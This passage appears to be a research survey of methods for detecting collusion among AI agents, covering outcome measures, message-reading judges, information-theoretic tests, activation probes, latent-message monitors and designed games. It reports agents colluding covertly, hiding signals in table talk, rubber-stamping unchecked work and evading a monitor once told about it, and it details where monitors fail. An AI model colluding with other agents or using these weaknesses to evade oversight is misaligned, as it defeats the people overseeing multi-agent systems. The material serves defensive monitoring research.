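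| Agent | Points earned | Best it could have earned by switching alone | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The total is 26, so the group's regret is 8. The coalition advantage is 4.5. Now suppose that A and B tell no lies but privately agree to claim the two best jobs before the others can, leaving C and D with the jobs worth 8 and 7. The total is 34 and no agent could do better by switching alone, so both measures are zero and neither would detect the deal.

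Coalition advantage and group regret can also give conflicting results. In the hospital task, some coalitions included the agent in charge of supplies. When Nakamura and colleagues told these coalitions to increase their own reward, they usually gained an advantage, but the group's regret stayed at 0.04–0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as in honest groups. When told to damage the result even at their own expense, the coalitions usually raised the group's regret, to as much as 0.3. An overseer would need to check both measures, because someone looking only at group regret would miss the self-serving coalitions and someone looking only at coalition advantage could miss the saboteurs.

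Honest agents also make mistakes, so regret alone is not evidence of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare each coalition with honest agents working on the same problems. All their experiments cost about $2,000. The main difficulties outside the laboratory are that few real tasks have a known best result and that calculating the coalition advantage requires knowing which agents to suspect.

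### Instructions to collude and signs of collusion

An agent can receive instructions to collude and fail to, or collude without instructions. Nakamura and colleagues describe an agent's motives by a weight λ between 0 and 1, as if the agent were maximising

(1 − λ) × the group's goal + λ × the coalition's goal.

The specified λ comes from the agent's instructions, and the observed λ is the value that its conduct suggests. Nakamura and colleagues look in the coalition advantage and the messages for signs that the observed λ is above zero, but they do not estimate its value. If the specified λ is zero and the observed one is not, they call the result unprompted collusion.

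| | The coalition gains an advantage | The coalition gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages look collusive | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper" |
| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

The message score was usually GPT-5.4's rating of the log from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear collusion), averaged over three versions of the question.

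In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents had a private channel but were given no hint of collusion. The comparison runs had only a public channel. In a second condition, the pair was also told to maximise its joint reward. The study tested 19 models.

| Change from runs without a private channel | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
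| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The two rows use different standards, because the regret measure counts any increase in the advantage, however small. If the private channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half the models by chance, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The regret results for the uninstructed pairs seem to show a lot of hidden collusion that the judge misses, but they could also have arisen by chance.

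The average changes suggest the opposite. Across the 19 models, the uninstructed pairs' judge score rose by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Their advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the true change could be zero. On this evidence, the private channel made the messages look more collusive but did not reliably benefit the pair. The averages are better evidence than the counts because they reflect the size of each change. Nakamura and colleagues rely on the averages when they describe unprompted collusion as mainly attempted.

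GPT-4.1-mini is a possible exception. Over 50 problems, the private channel increased the pair's advantage by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30) but raised the judge's score by only 0.13, so an overseer who read the messages would have noticed almost nothing. However, Nakamura and colleagues selected this model because its advantage had been high in the first ten problems, so the 2.18 estimate is probably too high.

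Pairs that intend to collude may be bad at it. Agents running on the model Kimi K2 gained little from colluding even when they chose their jobs first. They didn't take the better jobs that were available.

The term "unprompted collusion" may also overstate what happened. In the published example, one agent claims a job that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicates, which is how the task is supposed to work. Nakamura and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents more opportunity to talk.

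### How far to trust a judge of messages

To check the judge, three people rated 36 of the logs without knowing which condition each came from. Nakamura and colleagues compared the judge's ranking of the logs with the combined ranking of two of the people, then did the same for the third person. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Question | Judge | Third person |
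|---|---|---|
| Did collusion occur? | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Did agents try to tamper with decisions made in other channels? | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Did agents plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.57 | 0.53 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but 36 logs are too few to rule out a sizeable gap on the question about tampering. The comparison also tests only whether the judge and the people agree on how collusive a log looks, and both could be wrong about what the agents did.

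The agents' writing style may affect the scores. With a private channel, the judge score rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, which wrote more and were more willing to coordinate, but did not change for Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, which were terse. A smaller judge, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower scores overall, so an overseer comparing two populations needs to use the same judge for both. Even then, differences in score may reflect how much the agents write.

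A judge that reads agents' messages can miss collusion entirely or raise false alarms about honest groups. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) simulated 50 markets, each with three sellers and three buyers. In 40 of them, two sellers were colluding. A monitor that read only one colluding seller's messages detected no collusion in any of those 40 markets, while a monitor that read every seller's messages raised an alarm in nine of the ten honest markets. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that reading a full conversation did not reliably reveal which agents had agreed to cooperate.

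Reading messages works better when colluders write openly. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, the pair had instructions to collude, and a monitor reported any deals in their private channel to the whole group. Over 40 problems, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. But the monitor had access to that channel, and the agents had not adapted their messages to avoid detection.

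### Measuring dependence between actions

An overseer who cannot see messages or scores can still check whether one agent's actions help to predict another's. Mutual information measures how much they help, in bits. It is 0 if knowing one agent's action does not help, and 1 if that action determines the other agent's choice between two equally likely options.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, used the mutual information between players' actions to detect collusion in competitive games. Their method does not depend on the rules of a particular game, and they extended it to games like poker, where each player sees only part of the game.

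Suppose A and B each bid high or low in 100 auctions.

| | B bids high | B bids low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bids high | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A bids low | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Each agent bids high half the time, so its bids could look as random as coin tosses to someone who saw only that agent. If the two were independent, there would be about 25 auctions in each cell. Instead, B bids low in 80% of the auctions where A bids high. The mutual information is

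0.8 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.28 bits.

The agents may be taking turns to win, but two agents that ignore each other could also produce this table. Suppose half the auctions are in the morning, when A bids high 89% of the time and B 11%, and the rates are reversed in the afternoon. The expected table would be the same. Among the morning auctions alone, the mutual information would be close to zero, so an overseer could find the cause by comparing auctions held at the same time of day, but only if it knew which conditions might matter.

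Short records also exaggerate dependence. Two independent bidders would by chance show about 0.007 bits of dependence on average over 100 auctions, and about ten times as much over ten.

### Dividing the information into parts

Agents can also depend on one another in ways that comparing two of them at a time would miss. Riedl therefore divides the information that two agents' current actions give about a later event:

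total information = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

In these examples, each agent bids high half the time and the later event is a price rise.

| Behaviour of A and B | When the price rises | Information about the price |
|---|---|---|
| They always bid the same | When both bid high | 1 bit, redundant: either bid is enough |
| They bid independently | When A bids high | 1 bit, unique to A |
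| They bid independently | When their bids differ | 1 bit, synergistic: neither bid helps without the other |

In the last example, the mutual information between A's and B's bids is zero, and neither bid alone gives any information about the price. An observer would have to look at both bids and the later price together to find the pattern.

Riedl applied this method to the number-guessing game, mainly with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessing from 0 to 50. Identical behaviour makes it hard to hit the hidden total. If the target is 183, ten agents who all make the same guess can never hit it, because their total is always a multiple of ten. If they all guess 25, the total is 250 and they hear "too high". If they all then guess 12, the total is 120 and they hear "too low".

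Riedl tested 200 groups under each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas with an instruction to think about what the others might guess. For each pair of agents, he measured how much synergistic information their current guesses gave about the pair's next guesses. He then compared each group's median pair with shuffled data. The result was significant in 37% of the groups with plain instructions, 44% of those with only personas, and 18% of those also told to think about the others' guesses.

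Another test gave a much weaker result for individual groups. It measured how well a group's current error (its total minus the target) predicted its next error, then subtracted the information each agent's guess provided on its own. Only about 3.5% of groups had significant results, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined p-values of all 600 groups were highly significant. Combining groups can show that some dependence exists, but an overseer judging a single group would usually get no clear answer. The test can also miss real coordination because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that shares it.

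Having agents think about the others made their groups more predictable. The current guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error better than chance only in that condition. A third agent's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so the agents seem to have coordinated mainly by aligning with the shared feedback.

These differences did not make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Neither redundancy nor synergy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites this as evidence that a group needs both a common goal and complementary roles. An overseer therefore cannot infer from a high synergy score that a group is effective, and none of these scores shows whether a group's goal is harmful.

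### Copies of one model given the same input

The agents in each of Riedl's groups used the same model and received the same feedback, so their guesses could be related even if no agent took account of the others. Neither of Riedl's shuffles, which swap guesses between agents or shift them in time, necessarily removes the effect of a common input. Suppose two copies of a trading agent buy when the price is below 50 and sell otherwise, and that prices vary at random, with half below 50. The copies always act alike, so their actions share 1 bit of information. Shifting one copy's record by a few rounds reduces this to almost zero, so a test based on time shifts would report strong dependence even though neither copy affects the other. Swapping their actions within a round would correctly show no difference in roles. If the copies had different price limits, the same test might show a difference,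 even though they still did not influence each other.

A better null model includes the common input. Riedl simulated agents that follow the same fixed search rule and respond to the feedback without taking one another into account, then tested how far the real groups departed from this behaviour. The table compares the result with that of a simpler correction, which removes each agent's straight-line trend over time. Both rows give p-values for synergy between pairs, with each guess sorted into one of three levels.

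| What Riedl removed first | Plain | Personas | Personas, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.99 |
| Behaviour of the simulated agents | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

The choice of correction reverses the conclusion. Riedl considers the simulated agents the stricter comparison and concludes that only agents told to think about the others coordinated beyond what the shared feedback explains. This is plausible, since only those agents had instructions to complement one another. But a p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence when three conditions are tested, and adjusting for the three tests would raise it to 0.075. The simulated agents are also much simpler than GPT-4.1, and copies of GPT-4.1 may share tendencies that the simulated agents' search rule lacks.

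Comparing copies of the same model avoids this last problem. Denamganaï took the prompts that a colluding seller in his markets had received and replayed them to two fresh copies of the seller's model. One copy had the seller's private instructions and notes, and the other did not. He then reworded the partner's message without changing its meaning and measured how much each copy's pricing decisions changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different decisions. If similarity between copies were the whole explanation, both should react alike.

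When the sellers had a private convention, the informed copy's decisions changed by 0.48–0.59 more than the outsider's. In the other markets, including those where sellers colluded openly or only through a shared bonus, the difference was close to zero. The test therefore detects a private convention in the wording of messages, not collusion in general. It requires the agents' full prompts and the ability to rerun their model. Denamganaï also assumes that the colluders neither know about the test nor adapt to it.

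## Reading the internal activations of several agents together

Reading a model's activations requires access to the model itself, while rerunning it usually requires only an account with its developer's paid service. An overseer who can read activations can look for signs of collusion that never appear in the agents' messages.

### Training a probe on single agents

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a property from a model's activations. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to push the vote towards a particular option. One hospital committee had to choose which of two patients should receive a liver, and the colluders were told that a major donor favoured the weaker candidate. Colluders did not always comply,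 so Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 of 50 runs where both voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

The training has three steps:

1. Record the activations in the middle layers of the model at the end of each agent's public messages.
2. Put each activation on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight so that the weighted sum separates colluders from honest agents as well as possible.

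The weighted sum is the agent's deception score. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 2.0, and one with 0 and −1 would score −0.8. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and each model needs its own probe.

### Combining scores from several agents

Rose and colleagues compared five ways to turn measurements of four agents into one number for the group.

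| Method | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest deception score |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier's output, based on the scores' variance, range, average and Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier's output, based on all four agents' activations, joined in order of score and compressed to 50 numbers |
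| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of agents' activations, ignoring the deception scores |

If the scores are 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.0, Peak Suspicion gives 3.0 and Deception Split gives 2.6. Now suppose all four agents are honest, but an unfamiliar task raises each of their scores to 3.0. Peak Suspicion would still give 3.0, a false alarm, while Deception Split would give 0. But Deception Split would also give 0 if all four agents were colluding and had the same score.

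The threshold for Deception Split has to be well above zero, because the method picks the two highest scores after all the agents have been scored. If four honest agents' scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the split still averages about 1.3.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split both follow from a standard statistical method, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, under different assumptions. Peak Suspicion is the right test if one unknown agent's score rises above a known baseline, and Deception Split is right if a known number of agents' scores rise by the same amount above an unknown baseline. Both assume that scores are independent and normally distributed. An overseer rarely knows which case applies, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case.

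### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues' benchmark, NARCBench, has three settings. Core consists of the committee scenarios, which cover 17 fields. In this setting, the probe is tested on a field left out of its training. Transfer has six other kinds of task, such as slipping a security flaw through a code review or promoting a stock. In Stego, one agent counts cards at blackjack and hides the count in its table talk, and its partner uses the count to decide how much to bet. The probes were trained only on Core. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five methods.

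| Model | Core | Transfer | Best method on Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | Deception Split | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | Activation Alignment | 0.40–0.99 |

The probes' best results are impressive, especially on Stego, where reading the transcripts worked much less well. Claude models could not separate the colluding games from the honest ones without examples of this kind of code. When Claude Sonnet received examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding games.

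But an overseer has to choose a method before knowing which will do best. Activation Alignment performed best on Transfer for GPT-OSS and worst for the other three models.

High AUROCs also did not guarantee good detection at a low false-alarm rate. For Llama on Transfer, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This estimate is rough because Transfer has only 36 honest runs per model, so one false alarm gives a rate of nearly 3%.

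Collusion on Transfer was harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen3 agents, two to four of them colluding, Sorted Concatenation scored 0.64–0.74 on Transfer and the other methods scored 0.42–0.69. All five methods remained nearly perfect on Stego.

### Collusion without instructions

All the colluders in NARCBench were told to collude. To study collusion that arises without instructions, Rose and colleagues rebuilt another team's environment, in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault cuts their messages short, so neither agent can check the other's work properly, but they approved it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds.

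The probes transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.64. The three methods that use only the deception scores were at chance (0.49–0.51). The activations therefore contained some relevant information, but the direction learned from instructed colluders did not capture it.

The agents mentioned coordinating in only 2 of the 229 rounds, according to a language model that read their justifications and later reflections. They may have colluded silently or just judged badly, and Rose and colleagues accept that they can't yet tell which. They also counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, although their definition of collusion requires two or more agents that communicate.

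Reading the agents' messages may still be useful. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested episodes released with the study that introduced this environment. The agents in those episodes colluded openly in their channel, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.89. Mohsin and Rahman's own probe, trained on instructed collusion, performed at chance.

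### Dividing agents by their hidden states

A probe needs examples of collusion to learn from. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, instead look for groups of agents whose activations, or hidden states, vary together. They estimate the mutual information between every pair of agents' hidden states. These values become the weights of the links in a graph, and the method looks for the division that minimises

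(weight between groups ÷ total weight at group 1) + (weight between groups ÷ total weight at group 2).

A group's total weight is the sum of its members' individual link totals. Suppose A and B share 0.5 bits, C and D share 0.5 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1. Splitting the agents into A–B and C–D gives a score of 0.57, while splitting them into A–C and B–D gives 1.71 and separating A from the rest gives 1.33. Dividing by the total weights makes the method less likely to cut off a single weakly connected agent.

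Twelve agents can be divided into two groups in 2,047 ways, and the number doubles with each additional agent. The spectral method calculates one number for each agent from the graph, then puts agents with positive numbers in one group and those with negative numbers in the other. This approximates the best division without trying them all, and repeating it within each group finds smaller groups. But the method returns a division even when there are no groups, so Berg and colleagues also check whether links are stronger within the groups than between them.

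They first tested the method on 12 small neural networks trained to choose the same action as the rest of their group. The networks formed three groups of four, each containing two closer pairs. In four of five repetitions, the first division kept every group intact, and further divisions recovered all six pairs every time. When two agents swapped groups during training, their rewards soon returned to normal, but the graph showed the new groups.

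Berg and colleagues then tested whether the method would wrongly group agents that behaved alike but had no contact. They trained 12 agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, and standard clustering of their behaviour found three perfect groups. But when each agent received its own random inputs, the hidden states showed no groups. Links inside the proposed groups were only 1% stronger than those across them.

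This result depends on the inputs as much as on the method. When the same agents received the same inputs, the three groups appeared in their hidden states too. Agents that have no contact and receive independent inputs should have independent hidden states, whatever they learned earlier. The test would therefore miss colluders that had agreed on a fixed plan beforehand.

In the successful experiment, members of a group received the same target as an input, and the networks received nothing from one another. Their hidden states could therefore vary together only because of the shared targets. The graph did not show coordination as defined here, because the definition excludes the effects of common inputs. An overseer could still use the method to look for a hidden channel by giving agents independent inputs and checking whether their hidden states remain related. Berg and colleagues did not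 test a case like this.

Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model read short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the hidden state at each name stood in for an agent. When a text described two teams, the method recovered them in all five repetitions. In other texts, Alice and Bob were officially on one team, but Alice actually worked closely with Carol. The method returned the official teams every time, and it recovered who actually worked together only when they removed the team labels.

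If this also happens with real agents, a monitor could group them by their official teams and miss an alliance between members of different teams. Colluding agents might also hide by declaring false teams. An overseer could reduce this risk by removing team names from the text before recording the activations and comparing the resulting groups with the interaction log. But one small model's representation of four names is weak evidence about the hidden states of four interacting agents.

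### Monitoring messages sent as activations

Agents can also communicate by inserting one model's activations directly into another model's input. This can be faster than writing text, but the message never appears in a transcript. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for these "latent" messages with three layers:

1. **Is the message unusual?** The monitor compares the message with ordinary ones sent in the same context.
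2. **Does it change what the receiver does?** The monitor compares the receiver's likely actions with those in a matched run where the message is blocked or replaced by an ordinary one.
3. **Which internal features are unusual?** A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of features, looks for features that are rare or absent in ordinary messages.

The layers run in order, and each check counts only if the message has failed all the earlier ones. Kaur and colleagues set each threshold so that about 5% of ordinary messages would exceed it. Fitting the monitor requires only ordinary messages, so it could in principle detect unfamiliar codes.

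In the auctions, the second layer scores a message by adding the drop in the average bid to five times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the bids changed. Suppose a bidder would choose 10 or 20 with equal probability, but after a message it chooses 10 with 90% probability and 20 with 10%. Its average bid falls from 15 to 11, a drop of 4. The divergence is 0.37, and five times that is about 1.8, so the message scores about 5.8.

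The monitor had an average AUROC of 0.993 when sender and receiver used the same model, and 0.854 when they used different ones. Different models represent information differently, so Kaur and colleagues had to fit a translation between the models' activations, which may partly explain the drop.

Both AUROCs combine hidden messages with cases where the agents colluded openly in text, so neither measures how well the monitor detects hidden messages alone. The attack was also artificial, because Kaur and colleagues gave the sender a fixed code, optimised in advance to encourage low bids, and instructed the receiver to look for strategic intent in a private signal. The second layer needs the matched run, so using it on a real platform would require rerunning the receiver's decision.

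Kaur and colleagues also simulated auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, all using Qwen3-0.6B, with 10% or 20% of them in a cartel. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.917. In the largest auctions, monitoring every scheduled message within the cartel covered at most 20 of the 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs (0.202%).

This figure assumes that the overseer already knows which bidders are in the cartel. If all 100 bidders sent one message per round, the overseer would have to check 100 messages. If each bidder could write to every other bidder, that could rise to 9,900. With 9,900 messages, the first layer would pass about 500 ordinary ones to the second.

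### Instruction or decision?

A probe trained to separate two kinds of agents can use any difference between them. In Rose and colleagues' training data, every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise agents with a secret instruction, whether or not they decide to follow it.

Rose and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts by varying the wording of the instructions and giving all agents the same final question. They also trained a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, which failed, as it should have. But neither half had secret instructions, so this check doesn't show whether the main probe was responding to such instructions. The colluders in Transfer and Stego also had secret instructions.

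Mohsin and Rahman tested this directly with committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. They ran 1,000 collusion attempts and used five kinds of honest group as controls.

| Honest group | Episodes | What selected agents received |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 700 | Nothing extra |
| Benign coordination | 600 | A private channel and an honest reason to coordinate |
| Briefed decline | 300 | The collusion instruction, plus a note that they had declined |
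| Tacit preference | 150 | A preference for the colluders' option that they could state openly |
| Cost pressure | 150 | Nothing private; the chair publicly favoured the option on grounds of cost |

Mohsin and Rahman describe three pitfalls in the usual tests. The first is outcome leakage. If a test counts only successful collusion and scores the group after the vote, a monitor can succeed just by detecting the result. They say NARCBench's Core setting has this problem. The revised NARCBench paper is inconsistent about when Core activations were recorded, describing it as both during the discussion and at the final vote.

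The second pitfall is instruction presence, where a monitor responds to the instruction rather than the agent's decision. The most important control for this is the agents that declined, because they received the same instruction as the colluders.

The table shows how AUROCs changed under stricter tests. The third row is Mohsin and Rahman's reimplementation of AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. They rebuilt it because its code was not public.

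| Detector | Easier test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option | 0.990 after the vote | Detects nothing before the vote |
| Language models reading the public discussion | 0.97 after the vote | 0.67 before the vote |
| AcMAS, rebuilt | 0.93 for colluders against control agents | 0.57 for colluders against decliners |
| Rose and colleagues' type of probe | 1.00 for groups in NARCBench Core | 0.46 for colluders against decliners |
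| Probe also trained on the honest groups | 1.00 for colluders against decliners | 0.61 with the instruction and private messages removed |

Training on the honest groups did not clearly solve the problem. The improved probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it could have used an extra note in the decliners' instructions saying that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages and recorded the activations again, the probe could barely separate the two groups. The same test gave AUROCs of 0.75–0.80 on a code-review task and two larger models. Removing the text also gives the probe inputs unlike its training data, which could explain part of the drop in performance.

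Even without activations, a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from control agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its performance was close to chance when separating colluders from decliners.

The third pitfall, the public-record ceiling, affects comparisons between probes and monitors that read text. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor that was given the option each agent argued for in every public message. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 5% of attempts. The probe's large lead over text monitors therefore came mostly from its access to the instruction, not from better use of the same evidence.

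These findings cast serious doubt on the high scores in NARCBench. However, Mohsin and Rahman used different agents and did not rescore the Transfer and Stego runs, so they have not shown how much of those results the instruction explains.

### Finding the decision itself

To separate the decision from the instruction, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same invitation to collude and let them choose. In new scenarios, a probe trained on these choices distinguished agents that joined from those that refused almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). It still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instructions were removed, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe, so the activations do contain information about the decision.

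The best version of this probe caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 1 group in 1,000 colludes, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Its worst false alarms were for agents that coordinated honestly in private. Training it on more examples of agents' choices did not help.

In another test, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. The instruction-sensitive probe separated these agents from the controls with an AUROC of 0.995, so the probe does not respond only to text in the prompt. But at its old threshold, it also flagged 21–28% of the control groups. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected traces of the colluders' replies used in training rather than the goal itself.

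A probe that responds to instructions can still be useful when the overseer can't see those instructions, for instance after someone has hacked an agent. If the overseer can read the prompts, it can look for the instruction there. Colluders may also adapt to being monitored. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about the monitor and instructed the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55% at the same threshold. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

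### The cost of access

The probes need little computing power. Rose and colleagues trained and tested theirs on ordinary processors, and needed graphics processors only to run the agents and extract their activations. Storage needs can be larger. Mohsin and Rahman's raw activations take up about 120 gigabytes, but anyone with the model and the full prompts can regenerate them.

The main drawback of this method is that it requires access to every agent's model. Rose and colleagues list settings where this is realistic: a company running its own agents, tests before release, systems built on open-weight models, and developers monitoring their own models. A customer who uses a closed model through a developer's service usually can't read its activations.

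When agents come from several developers, a single overseer rarely has access to all the models. Suppose different companies run models X and Y in the six-agent table. The company running X could read the activations of A, C and E, but not those of B, which belongs to the same triangle as A and C. If A and B were colluding, the company could score A, but it could not compare A's activations with B's. Even if both companies cooperated, they would need a separate probe for each model and a way to put the scores on a common scale.

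## Designed games and limited inspection budgets

An overseer who can't read agents' activations may still control the situations the agents face, as an auction site or a ride-hailing platform does. The overseer can then create situations in which colluding agents would act differently from independent ones. In *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, Xu, Ling and Fang (2024) call the problem of working out which agents are colluding "coalition structure learning". In their model, the members of a coalition secretly coordinate to maximise their total payoff. Every agent belongs to exactly one coalition, possibly as its only member.

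### A game that separates partners from strangers

The basic test is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 points each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 point each |

The overseer proposes that both agents defect and watches whether either switches to cooperating. An independent agent has no reason to, because switching alone would give it 0 points instead of 1. Both defecting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. But if A and B are partners, they both switch, because cooperating raises their combined score from 2 points to 6.

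Testing every pair among 1,000 agents would take 499,500 games. The Iterative Grouping algorithm needs far fewer because it tests one agent against many others at once. The agent plays a separate dilemma with each of them in the same round, and its score is the total across those dilemmas. If anyone departs from the default, at least one of the others is the agent's partner, and the overseer finds a partner by repeatedly halving the list. The agent has no partner in the group if everyone keeps to the default.

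Suppose A, B and D form one coalition, C and F form another, and E is alone. The overseer sees only whether any agent departed from the default.

| Game | Who plays | Any departure? | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with B, C, D, E and F | yes | A has a partner |
| 2 | A with B and C | yes | B or C is a partner |
| 3 | A with B | yes | B is a partner |
| 4 | A with C, D, E and F | yes | A has another partner |
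| 5 | A with C and D | yes | C or D is a partner |
| 6 | A with C | no | D is a partner |
| 7 | A with C, E and F | no | A's coalition is complete |
| 8 | C with E and F | yes | C has a partner |
| 9 | C with E | no | F is C's partner, and E is alone |

This takes nine games, compared with 15 for testing every pair. It leaves out some redundant games that the published algorithm would include. Six agents can be divided into coalitions in 203 ways, and each game gives only a yes or a no, so no method can guarantee the answer in fewer than eight games.

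For n agents, Iterative Grouping needs at most n log₂ n + 3n games, or about 13,000 for 1,000 agents. By the same counting argument, any method needs at least about 6,400 in the worst case. Xu and colleagues prove that this gap becomes small relative to the number of games as the population grows.

### Hiding the test in an auction

Few platforms can make their users play Prisoner's Dilemmas, so Xu and colleagues also designed a version for auctions. The auctioneer sets a separate reserve price for each bidder. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or its own reserve price, whichever is higher, but it can refuse to buy. Xu and colleagues assume the auctioneer already knows what the item is worth to each bidder.

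Suppose an item is worth 10 to A, 7 to C, 4 to B and less to everyone else. To test whether A and B are partners, the auctioneer sets B's reserve price at 7 and everyone else's at 10. If all agents bid what the item is worth to them, A wins, pays 10 and gains nothing. Partners can do better if A bids 7 and B bids 10. B then wins, pays 7 and passes the item to A, for a joint gain of 3. If B were independent, it would lose 3 by paying 7 for an item it values at 4. The auctioneer can test A against several agents at once by lowering the reserve price for each of them.

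Each auction can test only the agent that values the item most, and the auctioneer doesn't choose which agent that is. For large populations of n agents, the expected number of auctions is at most about 4.16 n log₂ n, or about 41,500 for 1,000 agents. In simulations with 1,000 agents and a random number of coalitions, half the runs finished within 16,055 auctions and 99% within 19,510. The simulated bidders acted exactly as the theory predicts, so these results measure the method's speed but don't test whether real bidders would behave this way.

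The auction test has a weakness that the dilemma lacks. An independent A gains nothing however it bids, so it has no incentive to bid 10. If A noticed that it always paid its full value, it might start bidding less to hide that value, and the overseer could mistake this for collusion.

### Seeing which agents depart

In the 2024 method, the overseer learns only whether any agent departed from the default. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2025) let the overseer see which agents departed. The only decision in their basic game is whether B gives up 1 point so that A gains 2. B refuses if it is independent but accepts if it is A's partner, because the pair gains 1 point overall.

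All agents can now search for partners at the same time. In the first round, each agent faces this choice for a list of all agents with lower numbers. Each agent with a partner on its list then halves the list in each later round. For 1,000 agents, this takes at most 11 rounds instead of about 13,000 games.

However, the first round alone contains 499,500 choices, and one agent has to make 999 of them. If each agent could share games with at most ten others per round, the bound would rise to about 208 rounds.

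The auction version needs at most (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where n is the number of agents and c is the size of the largest coalition. For 1,000 agents in coalitions of up to five, the limit is about 67 rounds. But the overseer also chooses what each item is worth to each bidder, which a real auctioneer usually can't do. The improvement over the earlier auction method therefore comes partly from this control, not only from seeing who departed.

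### Applying the games to language-model agents

Neither paper tested language-model agents, and apparently no one has published a test of the method on them. According to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), research on how such agents form coalitions is largely missing. Nakamura and colleagues tested such agents for collusion, but not with games designed to reveal every coalition.

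Independent language-model agents may cooperate without agreeing to. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran Gemini agents in separate sessions with no messages between them. Agents told to consider only the current round settled on the Nash equilibrium. When the game had ten rounds and the prompt explained that everyone would profit from lower bids, the agents reduced their bids together.

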